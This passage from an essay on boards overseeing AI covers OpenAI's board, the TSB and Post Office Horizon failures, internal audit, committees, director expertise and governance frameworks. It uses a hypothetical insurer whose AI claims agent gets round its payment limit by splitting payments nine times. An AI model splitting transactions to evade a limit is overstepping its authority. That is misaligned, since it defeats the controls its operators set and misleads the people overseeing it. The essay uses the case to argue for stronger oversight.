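OpenAI won the case, but according to Fortune (2026) the jury did not decide whether the company had abandoned its charitable purpose or whether Altman had been candid with his board. It also left open whether Microsoft had helped in any breach and whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.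 All three fall before the launch of ChatGPT, so a finding that Musk's alleged harm came before those dates has no bearing on what the directors heard after the launch. The evidence about OpenAI's board is still contested testimony.

### TSB's migration and the Post Office's Horizon system

Official and commissioned investigations of two British computer failures give a firmer account of what directors were told and what they failed to ask. Both boards relied on what other people told them about the software, though neither system used the kind of AI that boards now discuss.

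The bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. Many customers could not get into their accounts for days, and some saw other people's accounts. SABIS, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the system and was to run it. The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB's board and reported in 2019. Management had told the directors that the move would take place about four months later than planned, although some of the work was as much as seven months behind. The directors did not ask how a four-month delay would be enough. SABIS had tested the performance of only one of the two data centres.

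British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. They found that the bank had relied on written assurances of readiness from its supplier SABIS. Those assurances rested partly on what SABIS's subcontractors expected to do rather than on work they had finished. The directors could have asked which tests each supplier had completed and requested the results.

The Post Office failure lasted far longer and did far more harm. From 1999, the state-owned company used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, and prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches when the system showed money missing. The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams found in the first volume of its report (2025) that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors. The company nevertheless continued to falsely claim that Horizon's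 data was always accurate.

Warnings nearly reached the board several times. In July 2013, the forensic accountants Second Sight reported that they had so far found no system-wide problem, but that software defects had affected 76 branches. An executive could quote the first half of that finding accurately and still leave the board with the wrong impression. The same month, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the company that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in prosecutions had not disclosed faults he knew about. Alice Perkins, then the chair, told the inquiry she had not seen this advice. The company's top lawyer, Susan Crichton, waited outside that month's board meeting while the chief executive presented Crichton's paper.

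In 2016, another barrister, Jonathan Swift, reviewed the matter for a new chair, Tim Parker, and recommended further work. On legal advice, Parker did not give the report to the other directors. At any of these points, directors could have asked to read the original advice and hear from its author. They could also have asked whether Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the branch knowing.

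At TSB and the Post Office, the supplier vouched for its own system, and directors accepted a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. At OpenAI and the Post Office, directors also relied heavily on a chief executive to pass on information from people with first-hand knowledge. All three boards had too little information about risk, and the directors of TSB and the Post Office also overestimated how reliable their software was.

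TSB's customers noticed the failure at once, and the bank could not deny it. Branch managers noticed Horizon's errors too, but each dealt with the Post Office alone, and it didn't believe them. An insurer's AI agent could fail in either way. If it stops paying claims, the board will hear within days. If it wrongly refuses one claim in fifty, each customer will complain separately, and staff who trust the agent may treat every complaint as an attempt to get money the customer isn't owed. The board therefore needs to know how many refusals an independent reviewer overturned, and that number should not come from the agent or its supplier.

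### Internal audit that reports to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. Their independence depends on who they report to, so many companies have the head of internal audit report to the board's audit committee as well as to an executive.

At the insurer, an auditor could trace a statement in the board pack, such as "85% accurate", back to the log. The auditor would find out who chose the 300 claims, recount the errors and search the payment records for split payments. If this second route also has a 41% chance of bringing a serious fact to the board, and the two routes fail independently, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.59²) that at least one succeeds. The routes won't be fully independent if the auditor starts from the same incomplete list of AI systems.

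Internal audit's best-known success was at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team discovered that the company had disguised about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments. Cooper took the discovery to the audit committee, although her department reported day to day to the finance chief who was behind the fraud. More broadly, Matthew Ege's *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with better internal audit. This doesn't prove that the auditors reduced misconduct, because well-run companies may have both honest managers and good auditors.

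Few auditors have tested an AI agent, and those who haven't may only check that the company has a signed AI policy. Audit plans also tend to cover a year, and the insurer might change its model twice in that time. The WorldCom fraud had run for more than a year before Cooper's internal auditors found it. The insurer could address some of these problems by hiring outside testers and having the auditors repeat a short set of checks whenever the model changes. Executives often influence the audit budget, so the audit committee should approve the money to pay for this work.

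### A direct channel for safety staff

Auditors check what their audit plan covers, while the engineers who run a system may see a problem on the day it appears. A direct channel lets the engineers report it to a named director without their manager's permission. Complaints made within management may be ignored. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026) reported emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

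*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found that US companies whose employees reported more problems through internal systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or employees may speak up more at companies that were already well managed. Most of the reports were not about AI.

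Executives can reasonably object that such a channel undermines them, and that part-time directors with 220-page board packs have no time to sort serious warnings from workplace grudges. Sutskever's memo, which did reach the directors, partly supports both objections because it rested largely on one colleague's account and the accused had no chance to answer. Written rules for the channel could require directors to obtain the original records, interview first-hand witnesses and hear the executive's side before acting, unless waiting would be dangerous. Staff also need protection from retaliation, or they will keep quiet.

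The rules should give directors options between doing nothing and dismissing the chief executive. Murati had serious complaints about Altman and still wanted him to stay. Most warnings about an AI system require a much smaller remedy than dismissal. If an engineer at the insurer found the nine split payments and wrote to the chair of the audit committee, the chair could have someone check the payment records that afternoon. The board could then suspend the agent's access to payments until staff fixed the limit.

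## Committees, expert directors, training and directors' own use of AI

An engineer at the insurer who finds the nine split payments needs to know which director to tell, and that depends on how the board has divided its work. The full board can oversee AI itself, or it can give the job to the audit committee, the risk committee, a technology committee or a new AI committee. It can also recruit a director who knows AI, train its current directors, and let directors use AI tools to prepare. Companies are trying all of these approaches, but there is little evidence so far about which ones improve directors' judgement.

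### Where AI sits on the board

EY, another large accounting and consulting firm, wants the full board to keep oversight of AI, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *AI Governance Taking Shape* (2026). That makes most sense for big decisions. If the insurer wants its AI agent to settle claims without a human check, someone has to weigh the expected savings against the possible damage, and a committee that sees only one of these can't do that. But a full board meets about seven times a year and has little time to review error logs.

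Companies that assign AI oversight to a committee most often choose the audit committee. The number of S&P 500 companies disclosing that a committee oversees AI more than tripled in 2025, according to an EY count reported in Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup August 1, 2025* (2025). Audit committee members are used to asking where a number came from, and might well notice that the claims agent's "85% accurate" is based on a check of 300 claims. However, boards mostly choose them for their knowledge of finance, and they may treat AI purely as something to control and overlook profitable uses.

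The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) found that nearly half of financial companies also have a risk committee, but far fewer companies in other industries do. A risk committee is a natural place to ask what happens if fraudsters get better AI, though it too may hear little about AI's benefits.

Technology committees are still unusual, although the share of S&P 500 boards with one rose from 8% in 2019 to 15% in 2024, according to MIT Sloan's *Successful companies now have AI-savvy boards*. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, reports that oversight of AI has been shifting towards them since 2023. These committees have time to question engineers and compare projects. But they may also attract the directors keenest on technology, and people who have championed a project for a year find it hard to call it a failure. A technology committee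 is therefore more likely to expect too much of AI than too little.

Only 6% of boards have a dedicated AI committee, according to NACD figures reported by Axios. Such a committee can study AI in depth, but AI now affects so much of a company's work that the committee's job overlaps with those of the other committees. A frontier developer has a stronger case for a separate committee, and OpenAI's board has one for safety. At the insurer, a committee would probably just add another stage at which facts can be lost before they reach the full board.

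When committees' duties overlap, each may leave a problem to the other. Suppose the claims agent pays the wrong amount and also sends the customer someone else's records. The audit committee might treat this as a data breach and leave it to the technology committee, which might treat it as a payment error and leave it to the audit committee. Written terms of reference help, and nearly half of US investors in a survey reported by the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) wanted responsibility for AI set out in committee charters or similar documents. At the insurer, the full board could decide how much authority the agent gets, while the audit committee checks its error figures and the risk committee keeps the list of incidents.

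### How many directors know about AI

Companies have been much quicker to warn investors about AI than to appoint directors with expertise in it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 83% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Only 2.7% of their directors had disclosed expertise in AI, up from 1.5% in 2021.

The 83% shows that most large companies acknowledge AI risk in writing. It is weaker evidence about their directors, because lawyers usually draft these warnings, and once most competitors mention a risk, leaving it out looks careless.

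Comparing 83% with 2.7%, as Business Chief (2026) does, is also misleading because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of directors. With an average of 10.7 directors per board, 2.7% of directors could put one expert on each of about 29% of boards. It is fairer to compare the 83% with the 22% of S&P 500 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025 (ISS-Corporate, 2026). The gap is still large, although some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it.

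Published counts of directors' expertise differ mostly because they measure different things. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from the shareholder voting adviser ISS, records whether each of 3,048 US companies of all sizes has at least one director with AI skills. Other counts cover technology expertise in general.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise | 2.7% |
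| The Conference Board | S&P 500 directors with disclosed technology expertise | 51% |
| Spencer Stuart, cited by Business Chief | New S&P 500 directors with technology experience | 46% |
| ISS | US companies with at least one AI-skilled director | 16% |
| A report cited by Axios | S&P 500 companies with at least one director with AI-related expertise | 13% |

Technology experience is a poor measure of AI knowledge. As Business Chief points out, a retired telecoms chief and a specialist in AI governance would both count as having technology experience. Definitions of AI expertise also vary. In the last two rows, the S&P 500 scores lower than the wider market, even though the largest companies usually disclose the most. The most likely explanation is that the two counts defined expertise differently.

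The Conference Board's announcement gives 51% as a share of directors in one place and as a share of companies in another. Its 2025 report counts directors, but warns that companies describe their own directors' skills and may be advertising their priorities. So none of these figures shows how many directors could spot a bad test of an AI agent.

### Recruiting for fit

More directors value cultural fit than specialist knowledge in new colleagues. In PwC's 2026 survey, 81% called fit with the board's culture and ways of working very important in a candidate, and 27% said the same of specialist expertise in subjects such as AI, cybersecurity or sustainability. They rated each quality separately, so a director could call both very important.

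Boards can reasonably want fit, because directors have to make decisions together and an expert nobody can work with is little use. But PwC's category doesn't distinguish a candidate who listens well from one who rarely disagrees. The insurer's directors could also cite poor fit if they turned down someone who insisted on seeing the claims log.

Many directors are also dissatisfied with their own boards. PwC found that 55% thought at least one colleague should leave the board. Of those, 39% (about a fifth of all directors surveyed) gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Only 36% of the dissatisfied directors said their board considered skills gaps when planning its future membership.

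Recruiting experts changes boards slowly. The Conference Board's 2025 report found that 44% of S&P 500 companies appointed no new director that year. Among new S&P 500 directors in 2026, 37% were current or former chief executives, up from 23% in 2021, and the average age was 60.1, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*. An expert's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who stopped working with AI in 2023 has never built anything with the agents that companies now use, and may underestimate them as badly as anyone else on the board.

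### Whether attention and expertise improve results

Several surveys link attentive boards to better results from AI. For *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders. It classed a board's oversight as strong if the board had taken part in AI briefings, set expectations for AI policy and made AI part of its regular oversight. Just 11% had done all three. When asked why their AI was underperforming, 34% of respondents from companies with such boards said it wasn't, compared with 8% of the whole sample. Since the whole sample includes the 11%, the figure for everyone else must be about 5%.

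The link that Protiviti found between high returns and discussing AI at every meeting fits the same pattern. Protiviti also reports that 95% of organisations confident in their ability to integrate AI saw significant returns, compared with 33% of those that lacked confidence, but the returns could easily have caused the confidence.

Neither survey shows that the board's attention caused the success. The same pattern could arise if boards made no difference. In an invented example, AI succeeds at 40% of 100 large companies and 10% of 100 small ones, whatever their boards do. Large companies have more staff to prepare briefings, so 60 of them have attentive boards, compared with 10 of the small ones. A survey would then find that AI succeeded at 25 of the 70 companies with attentive boards (36%) and 25 of the other 130 (19%).

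Respondents were also describing their own companies, and those who were proud of their company may have rated both its board and its AI generously. Strong oversight may not solve every problem. In Grant Thornton's data, respondents from companies with strong oversight were more likely to blame insufficient training for AI that had failed or underperformed (40%, against 31% overall), though they may have been further along with AI and noticed more problems.

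Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured performance using financial results rather than opinions. They searched directors' biographies for signs of digital and AI knowledge and classified 26% of boards as savvy in both. Companies with these boards had a return on equity, or profit as a share of shareholders' money, 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the others were 3.8 points below. The researchers thought the successful companies were probably larger and more highly valued. A profitable technology company will also find it easier to attract directors who know AI.

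Their earlier work gives another reason for caution. In 2019, 24% of boards counted as digitally savvy, and their companies did about 30% better than competitors on several measures. By 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the advantage had disappeared. Perhaps digital knowledge stopped being an advantage once most boards had it. But companies may also have learned which terms to include in directors' biographies to make them look digitally savvy, and the same could now happen with AI.

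Studies of older technology suggest that committees and experts have mixed effects. In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (2016), Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues found that companies with technology committees were more likely to report a breach, mainly when the committee was new. A new committee may uncover breaches that others missed, or a company may form a committee because criminals are already attacking it. More reported breaches in a committee's first years therefore don't prove that it has failed.

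Experts can also make a board bolder. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with a larger share of financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and did worse during it. The finding may not apply to AI experts, and the risks may have looked sensible at the time. Still, a board that appoints an AI expert in the hope of becoming more cautious could end up taking more risk.

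Many boards with any AI knowledge depend on one director for it. ISS found 481 companies with an AI-skilled director, about 400 of them (83%) in five industries. Only 128 companies in those industries had two or more such directors, so about two-thirds relied on one. ISS warns of the risk if that director leaves. Relying on one expert can also do harm while that person is still on the board, if the other directors stop asking questions.

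Suppose the insurer's expert judges proposals about AI correctly 80% of the time and five other directors are each right 70% of the time. If everyone defers to the expert, the board is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the five would be right 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. In practice they all read the same board pack and will often make the same mistake, so the expert is probably worth having. The board could get some of the benefit of both by having the other directors write down their views before the expert speaks.

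### Training by management

Most boards try to train the directors they already have. For its report *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte worked with the Society for Corporate Governance to survey people, mostly corporate secretaries and lawyers, at 92 listed companies. In the previous six months, 77% of the boards had received briefings or education sessions from management, and 26% had heard from outside experts. Only 14% had considered AI expertise when recruiting.

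Management's briefings are useful because management knows the company's systems best. But in these briefings, executives who want a budget are teaching the directors who have to question them. A director could learn more about AI in general and also become more inclined to overestimate the company's own project.

Directors are split on who should have the knowledge. In an NACD survey cited by EqualAI (2026), a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, 26% called director education and expertise the most critical factor in overseeing AI well, and 25% emphasised having the right management team. Axios reports that only 17% of boards have an education plan for AI.

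Few boards check whether training works. Only 4% of the boards in Deloitte's survey had made knowledge of AI a factor in evaluating directors or committees. Attendance is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether training helped. A consultant who had half an hour of training on GPT-4 could still do worse than one who had none. To test a briefing, the insurer could ask directors to forecast the claims agent's results before and after it, then compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts.

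### Directors' own use of AI

Many directors now use AI to prepare for meetings, often without telling the company. OnBoard (2026), which sells software for running board meetings, surveyed 531 people who work on or with boards. Of the directors surveyed, 92% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 69% a year earlier. In Deloitte's survey, 71% of respondents didn't know whether their boards had used AI for meeting-related activities.

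Both results can be true, since OnBoard asked directors about themselves and Deloitte mostly asked the staff who support them. But OnBoard's 92% is probably too high for large companies. Its respondents included directors of non-profit organisations, and more than half of those who used AI used it to write or tidy up minutes, a job that large companies give to a secretary.

Boards' rules have not kept up with directors' use of AI. OnBoard found that 63% of boards had no formal policy on AI, and in Deloitte's survey 51% of listed companies had no policy or guidance specific to their board. Only 8% told directors to check AI output or its sources. OnBoard calls a written policy the best predictor of an effective board, because 88% of respondents with an enforced policy said their board had become more effective, compared with 55% of those without any policy. But only about 32 respondents (6%)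 had an enforced policy, and OnBoard sells a product that would help boards comply with one.

The risk to confidentiality is easier to establish. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were the most popular tools, and OnBoard says that providers of consumer accounts may train future models on what users upload unless users turn this off. Company accounts usually have stricter terms, but OnBoard doesn't report how many directors had one. The insurer's pack might contain a takeover plan or details of customers' claims. Stored conversations could also be disclosed in a lawsuit. In *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), Megan Pantelides of Board Intelligence raises the same concern about AI tools that record everything directors say in a meeting.

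A ban on directors' use of AI would be hard to enforce and would deprive them of useful help. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director who has AI argue against every acquisition, and another who now asks questions that would never have come up before. Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. Giving directors an approved tool with clear rules seems better than leaving each of them to choose one.

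### What is lost in a summary

In OnBoard's survey, 54% of the directors who used AI had it summarise board papers. Packs average 220 pages, so reading a summary may be better than not reading them at all. But an AI summary on top of management's own adds another stage at which a serious fact can be left out. If the fact had an 80% chance of getting through this fifth stage, as with each of the first four, its chance of reaching the board would fall from 41% to 33%.

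Ten directors who skim a long board pack will each notice different things. If each has a 20% chance of spotting an awkward sentence on page 140, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one does. If all ten instead read a summary by the same AI system, and it leaves that sentence out, nobody will raise it. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers warns in Birchall's article that dependence on AI could become a new source of groupthink.

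AI could help more if directors used it to search for problems. A director could ask it to find figures that contradict each other, or measures that were reported last quarter but are missing now. It can still search only what management has supplied. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a company whose board approved a safety plan based on surveys of the company's own employees. Accidents fell among employees but rose at sites run by contractors, whom the surveys had left out. An AI summary of those surveys would have left them out too.

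Chief executives' use of AI could reduce the number of problems that reach the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a chief executive can solve half of the problems that come up. The board can help with the rest, but asking for help looks like weakness and makes dismissal more likely. The chief executive can ask AI privately, without that risk. If AI can solve 40% of the problems the chief executive can't, the number worth taking to the board falls from 50 to 30 out of every 100.

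Shareholders in the model respond by choosing a friendlier board, so the chief executive has less to fear from asking. Such a board is also more likely to keep a chief executive it ought to replace. Giving directors AI as well reduces the effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their skills much more than the chief executive's. Nobody has yet tested this in real companies. The model also treats the board as one person and leaves out other sources of information, such as internal auditors. It predicts that a board that relies on its chief executive for information will hear about fewer problems and so underestimate risk.

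### Human boards against an AI board

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (2025), Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues from the business schools INSEAD and Wharton tested AI as a replacement for the whole board. They gave the same business case and agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. The human boards met for two hours. Independent experts and AI assessors then judged all seven boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance.

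The AI board did better on almost everything. By Stern's account, assessors found that the human boards went back and forth over options, made limited use of their papers and rarely set concrete targets. The chatbots cited figures from the documents, noticed discrepancies and specified next steps. They did worse at the informal, personal side of board work.

This is more a demonstration than a measurement because it involved only one AI board and one case. If all seven boards had been equally good, the AI board would still have had a one-in-seven chance of coming first. The eight criteria aren't independent, because a well-organised discussion scores well on most of them. AI assessors may also prefer the way chatbots write, and the human experts would probably have recognised a transcript by chatbots. No company carried out the AI board's decision, so nobody could check whether it would have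 made more money or avoided more harm.

The case also suited AI because the documents contained everything the boards needed. The BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, criticizes laboratory studies of AI in business generally on this ground, since real executives face problems that nobody has framed for them, often with missing or wrong data. However, the experiment took place in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The results are fair evidence that directors who never prepare with AI underestimate its usefulness, but they do little to show that AI could replace directors.

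Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has nevertheless given an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board. Birchall reports that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal, and that the fund is keeping it as a pilot. Yakubovich and colleagues more modestly recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and find weaknesses in a plan.

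The insurer could try that before its next meeting. Given the board pack, a panel of chatbots would correctly quote "12,000 claims handled, 85% accurate" and might generate a question about how staff had measured the accuracy. The panel could not detect the nine split payments from the pack, but with access to the payment records it might detect them before any director did.

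## What governance frameworks ask of a board and what they leave out

Government agencies, standards bodies and directors' associations have published governance frameworks that give directors a starting point for what to ask about AI. The frameworks describe the steps and roles a company needs to manage AI risk. Most are voluntary, and they overlap a good deal. They are useful lists of tasks, but each company has to decide how often to do them, how much risk is too much and who may switch a system off. A board can have all the right documents and still underestimate the risk if nobody makes those decisions.

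### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts 72 outcomes into four groups:

| Group | What the company does | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and review dates, and keeps a list of AI systems | The claims agent is on the list and has an owner |
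| Map | Describes what a system is for and whom it could help or harm | The agent pays burst-pipe claims and could pay a forged bill |
| Measure | Tests the system before use and regularly afterwards | Staff check 300 claims |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, ranks the risks and prepares for failures | Management limits the agent's payments and plans how to switch it off |

To use the framework, a company has to collect test results, legal requirements, and reports from users and suppliers. It should end up with a decision on whether to use each system, a ranked list of risks, and plans for monitoring and incidents.

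None of the 72 outcomes mentions a board of directors. They make "executive leadership" responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST's companion Playbook suggests some actions for directors. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the US privacy organisation EPIC, lists two of them, setting up board committees for AI risk and defining reasonable risk tolerances.

NIST wrote this version before companies used AI agents on any scale, and is now revising it.

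### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how to run an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which a company controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard.

The company starts from its own AI uses and their risks. Saeri and colleagues explain that it must list every control in the standard in a statement and justify including or excluding each one. Top management must also review the whole system at planned intervals. A director short of time could read only the exclusions and ask whether the reasons still hold.

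Certification covers how a company manages AI, so it does not guarantee that any particular agent is accurate. The insurer could hold a valid certificate while its claims agent got 15% of decisions wrong, provided management had recorded and accepted this risk.

### Guides for directors

Directors' guides are shorter and address the board itself. EqualAI wants boards to make sure the company has adequate processes to identify, escalate and mitigate AI risks, and recommends the NIST framework to help judge them. In *Director Essentials*, NACD asks directors to examine how the company uses AI, which committees should oversee it and whether the board has the right members. Directors question management, and the result should be a clear division of work among the committees.

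This is about as much as a part-time director can do, but "adequate" is a loose standard. The insurer's management could show the board a good process for escalating incidents, and the nine payments that the agent split to get round its limit would still go unreported if nobody had classed them as incidents.

Pellet's *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* quotes a more demanding rule from Brian Stafford, chief executive of the governance software company Diligent. He says that when AI causes a bad outcome, someone owns the decision, someone owns the controls and someone owns escalation. A board can check this by asking for the name of the person responsible for each.

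### Singapore's framework for AI agents

The most specific guidance on agents comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which launched a framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

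IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) begins with an assessment of each proposed use. Possible harm is greater if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Failure is more likely if the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps, or it handles material from outside the company. The insurer's claims agent has nearly all of these risk factors. It reads private documents, makes payments that the insurer may never recover, and receives photographs and bills from strangers.

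The company then limits what the agent may do, decides which actions need human approval, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it. IMDA counts board members, executives and department heads among the "key decision makers", who set the goals, permitted uses and limits on data access, and choose the overall approach, including how staff escalate problems.

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, set such limits by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By the same tests, the insurer might let its agent answer questions about a claim's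 progress, require approval for larger payments and keep the agent away from customers' bank details.

IMDA also prefers limits built into a system to limits written into an agent's instructions. A built-in limit would have made a difference at the insurer. An agent told not to pay more than £1,000 can make two payments of £600, but a payment system that adds up everything paid on a claim would block the second.

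Counting how often staff overrule an agent is also useful, because a low rate may mean they approve whatever they see. If 15 of every 100 decisions by the claims agent are wrong and reviewers overrule only 2, at least 13 wrong decisions get through.

### Risk appetite and the risk register

Boards had two tools for managing risk long before AI. A risk appetite statement sets out the kinds and amount of risk the board will accept. A risk register lists what could go wrong, usually with a score for each risk. Management prepares both, and the board approves the statement and sees the highest-scoring risks.

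NIST uses the term "risk tolerance" for an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that the framework does not prescribe a tolerance and that organisations without established guidelines should define a reasonable one. *Manage*, part of NIST's Playbook, suggests that organisations regularly review their tolerance using monitoring results.

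A typical statement for the insurer might be: "We have a low appetite for wrongful payments and a moderate appetite for innovation in claims." Nobody could tell from this whether 1,800 wrong decisions in a quarter were too many. If the statement capped the agent's error rate at 15% of decisions, directors could at least see when the agent had exceeded the limit.

The register has a different problem. Staff commonly score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. In this invented example, a likelihood of 1 means less than once in ten years and 5 means several times a year:

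| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong amount on an ordinary claim | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The agent sends a customer's records to someone else | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Fraudsters use better AI to forge bills | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| The agent gets round its payment limit | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Staff gave the last risk a likelihood of 1 because they found no case of it among the 300 claims they checked. It happened nine times in the quarter, so its likelihood should be 5 and its score 20, the highest on the list. Because staff scored it 4, it probably won't appear in the board pack.

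A check of 300 claims was likely to miss all nine. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it low. Saeri and colleagues add that past incidents are a poor guide to future harm from AI because the systems change so fast.

Multiplying likelihood and impact scores also hides differences that matter to a board. A trivial mistake that happens every day (5 × 1) gets the same score as a disaster that could close the company but will probably never happen (1 × 5).

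### How many companies use these tools

Good figures on adoption are scarce, because companies can use NIST's framework without registering and an ISO certificate may cover only part of a business. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) describes a Diligent survey in which 22% of directors of listed companies said their board had formal policies on AI governance or oversight. Another 60% said their board had discussed the subject or planned to. Diligent published the survey in September 2025, so the share with formal policies has probably risen since.

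Directors themselves seem to think they are behind in overseeing AI. Pellet reports that in a more recent survey by Diligent and the magazine Corporate Board Member, they ranked AI as both their top priority for capital investment and the most overlooked area of board oversight. Diligent sells governance software, so it benefits from that result.

Too much procedure can also hold a company back. An analyst at Gartner told Bloomberg Government that some companies get stuck because they take too long to approve uses of AI. A board at such a company may be underestimating how much the company could earn from AI, or may simply have set up a slow approval process.

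### The claims agent between two annual reviews

Suppose the insurer adopts the NIST framework and management completes every step before the board's January review. The agent has passed its tests and is allowed to pay claims of up to £1,000. The board accepts the remaining risk and plans to review it again in a year.

In March, the developer updates the model behind the agent. The insurer's staff don't notice, and January's test results describe a system the company no longer uses. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) lists silent changes by a model's provider among the new kinds of failure that agents bring.

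In April, management lets the agent correct customers' bank details, which saves staff some dull work. Changing bank details and making payments may each look safe enough, but an agent that can do both may send a customer's money to a fraudster who writes a convincing email.

Managers may also raise the payment limit by up to 25% without asking the board. They raise it by the full 25% every two months because the agent seems to be doing well. After six rises the limit has gone from £1,000 to about £3,800 (£1,000 × 1.25⁶), although nobody proposed an increase that large.

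By September, fraudsters are using better AI models to forge more convincing bills. The likelihood of this risk in the register is still 2 because the insurer has caught few forgeries, but it may have caught few because they are now harder to detect.

In October, a claims manager discovers the split payments and wants to suspend the agent. That would delay thousands of customers, and the finance department is counting on the savings. The risk appetite statement sets no threshold for stopping the agent, and the manager isn't sure who can authorize that. So the decision has to wait until the next committee meeting.

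Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. They are promoting their own system for this, but the insurer could do it with a payment cap and a manager who is allowed to switch the agent off.

### The reply that frameworks are meant to be adapted

Defenders of the frameworks can object that the insurer used them badly. NIST describes its framework as flexible and its actions as something other than a checklist. It could hardly set one error rate for a hospital and a retailer, and any figure from 2023 would be out of date. The texts support much of this defence:

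| Weakness at the insurer | What the texts already contain | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | NIST wants continuous risk management and has each organisation set its own review dates | Reviews as frequent as the changes |
| Likelihood taken from past incidents | NIST also lists expected use, outside feedback and other data | Tests for things that haven't happened yet |
| Growing permissions | IMDA recommends the minimum access an agent needs, and suggests a full review when its autonomy changes | A total limit that only the board can raise |
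| Suppliers' updates | NIST wants companies to monitor outside models, and IMDA lists model updates as a reason for a review | A contract that obliges the supplier to give notice |
| No level for stopping | NIST would halt a system whose risk is unacceptable, and IMDA recommends alert thresholds | The number |
| Nobody with clear power to stop | NIST wants companies to assign responsibility for deactivating systems | The name |

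An insurer that followed these texts closely would have avoided most of its trouble. The yearly review in particular was the board's choice.

But the same flexibility makes it easy to comply on paper. A company that reviews its agent once a year has set a review date, just like one that reviews it weekly. NIST acknowledges that its framework alone will not create the accountability and incentives that risk management needs, which take commitment from senior people. The last two rows of the table matter most in an emergency, but a company is likely to put them off because they require deciding in advance when it will give up the savings.

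IMDA's framework is more precise, but it also leaves the final decisions to the company. It recommends ways to take agents offline and suggests ending their use after a catastrophic malfunction. Its example of how to divide responsibilities assigns duties to leaders, product teams, security teams and users, but doesn't give any of them the power to stop an agent.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge in public

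Outsiders can rarely see whether companies have adapted a framework well or even listed the right risks. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, therefore studied what large companies say in public. They published their results in October 2026.

The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Its 539 documents, collected mostly in January and February 2026, included an annual report from every company. An AI model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed every classification. A passage counted as an acknowledgement if the company recognised that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

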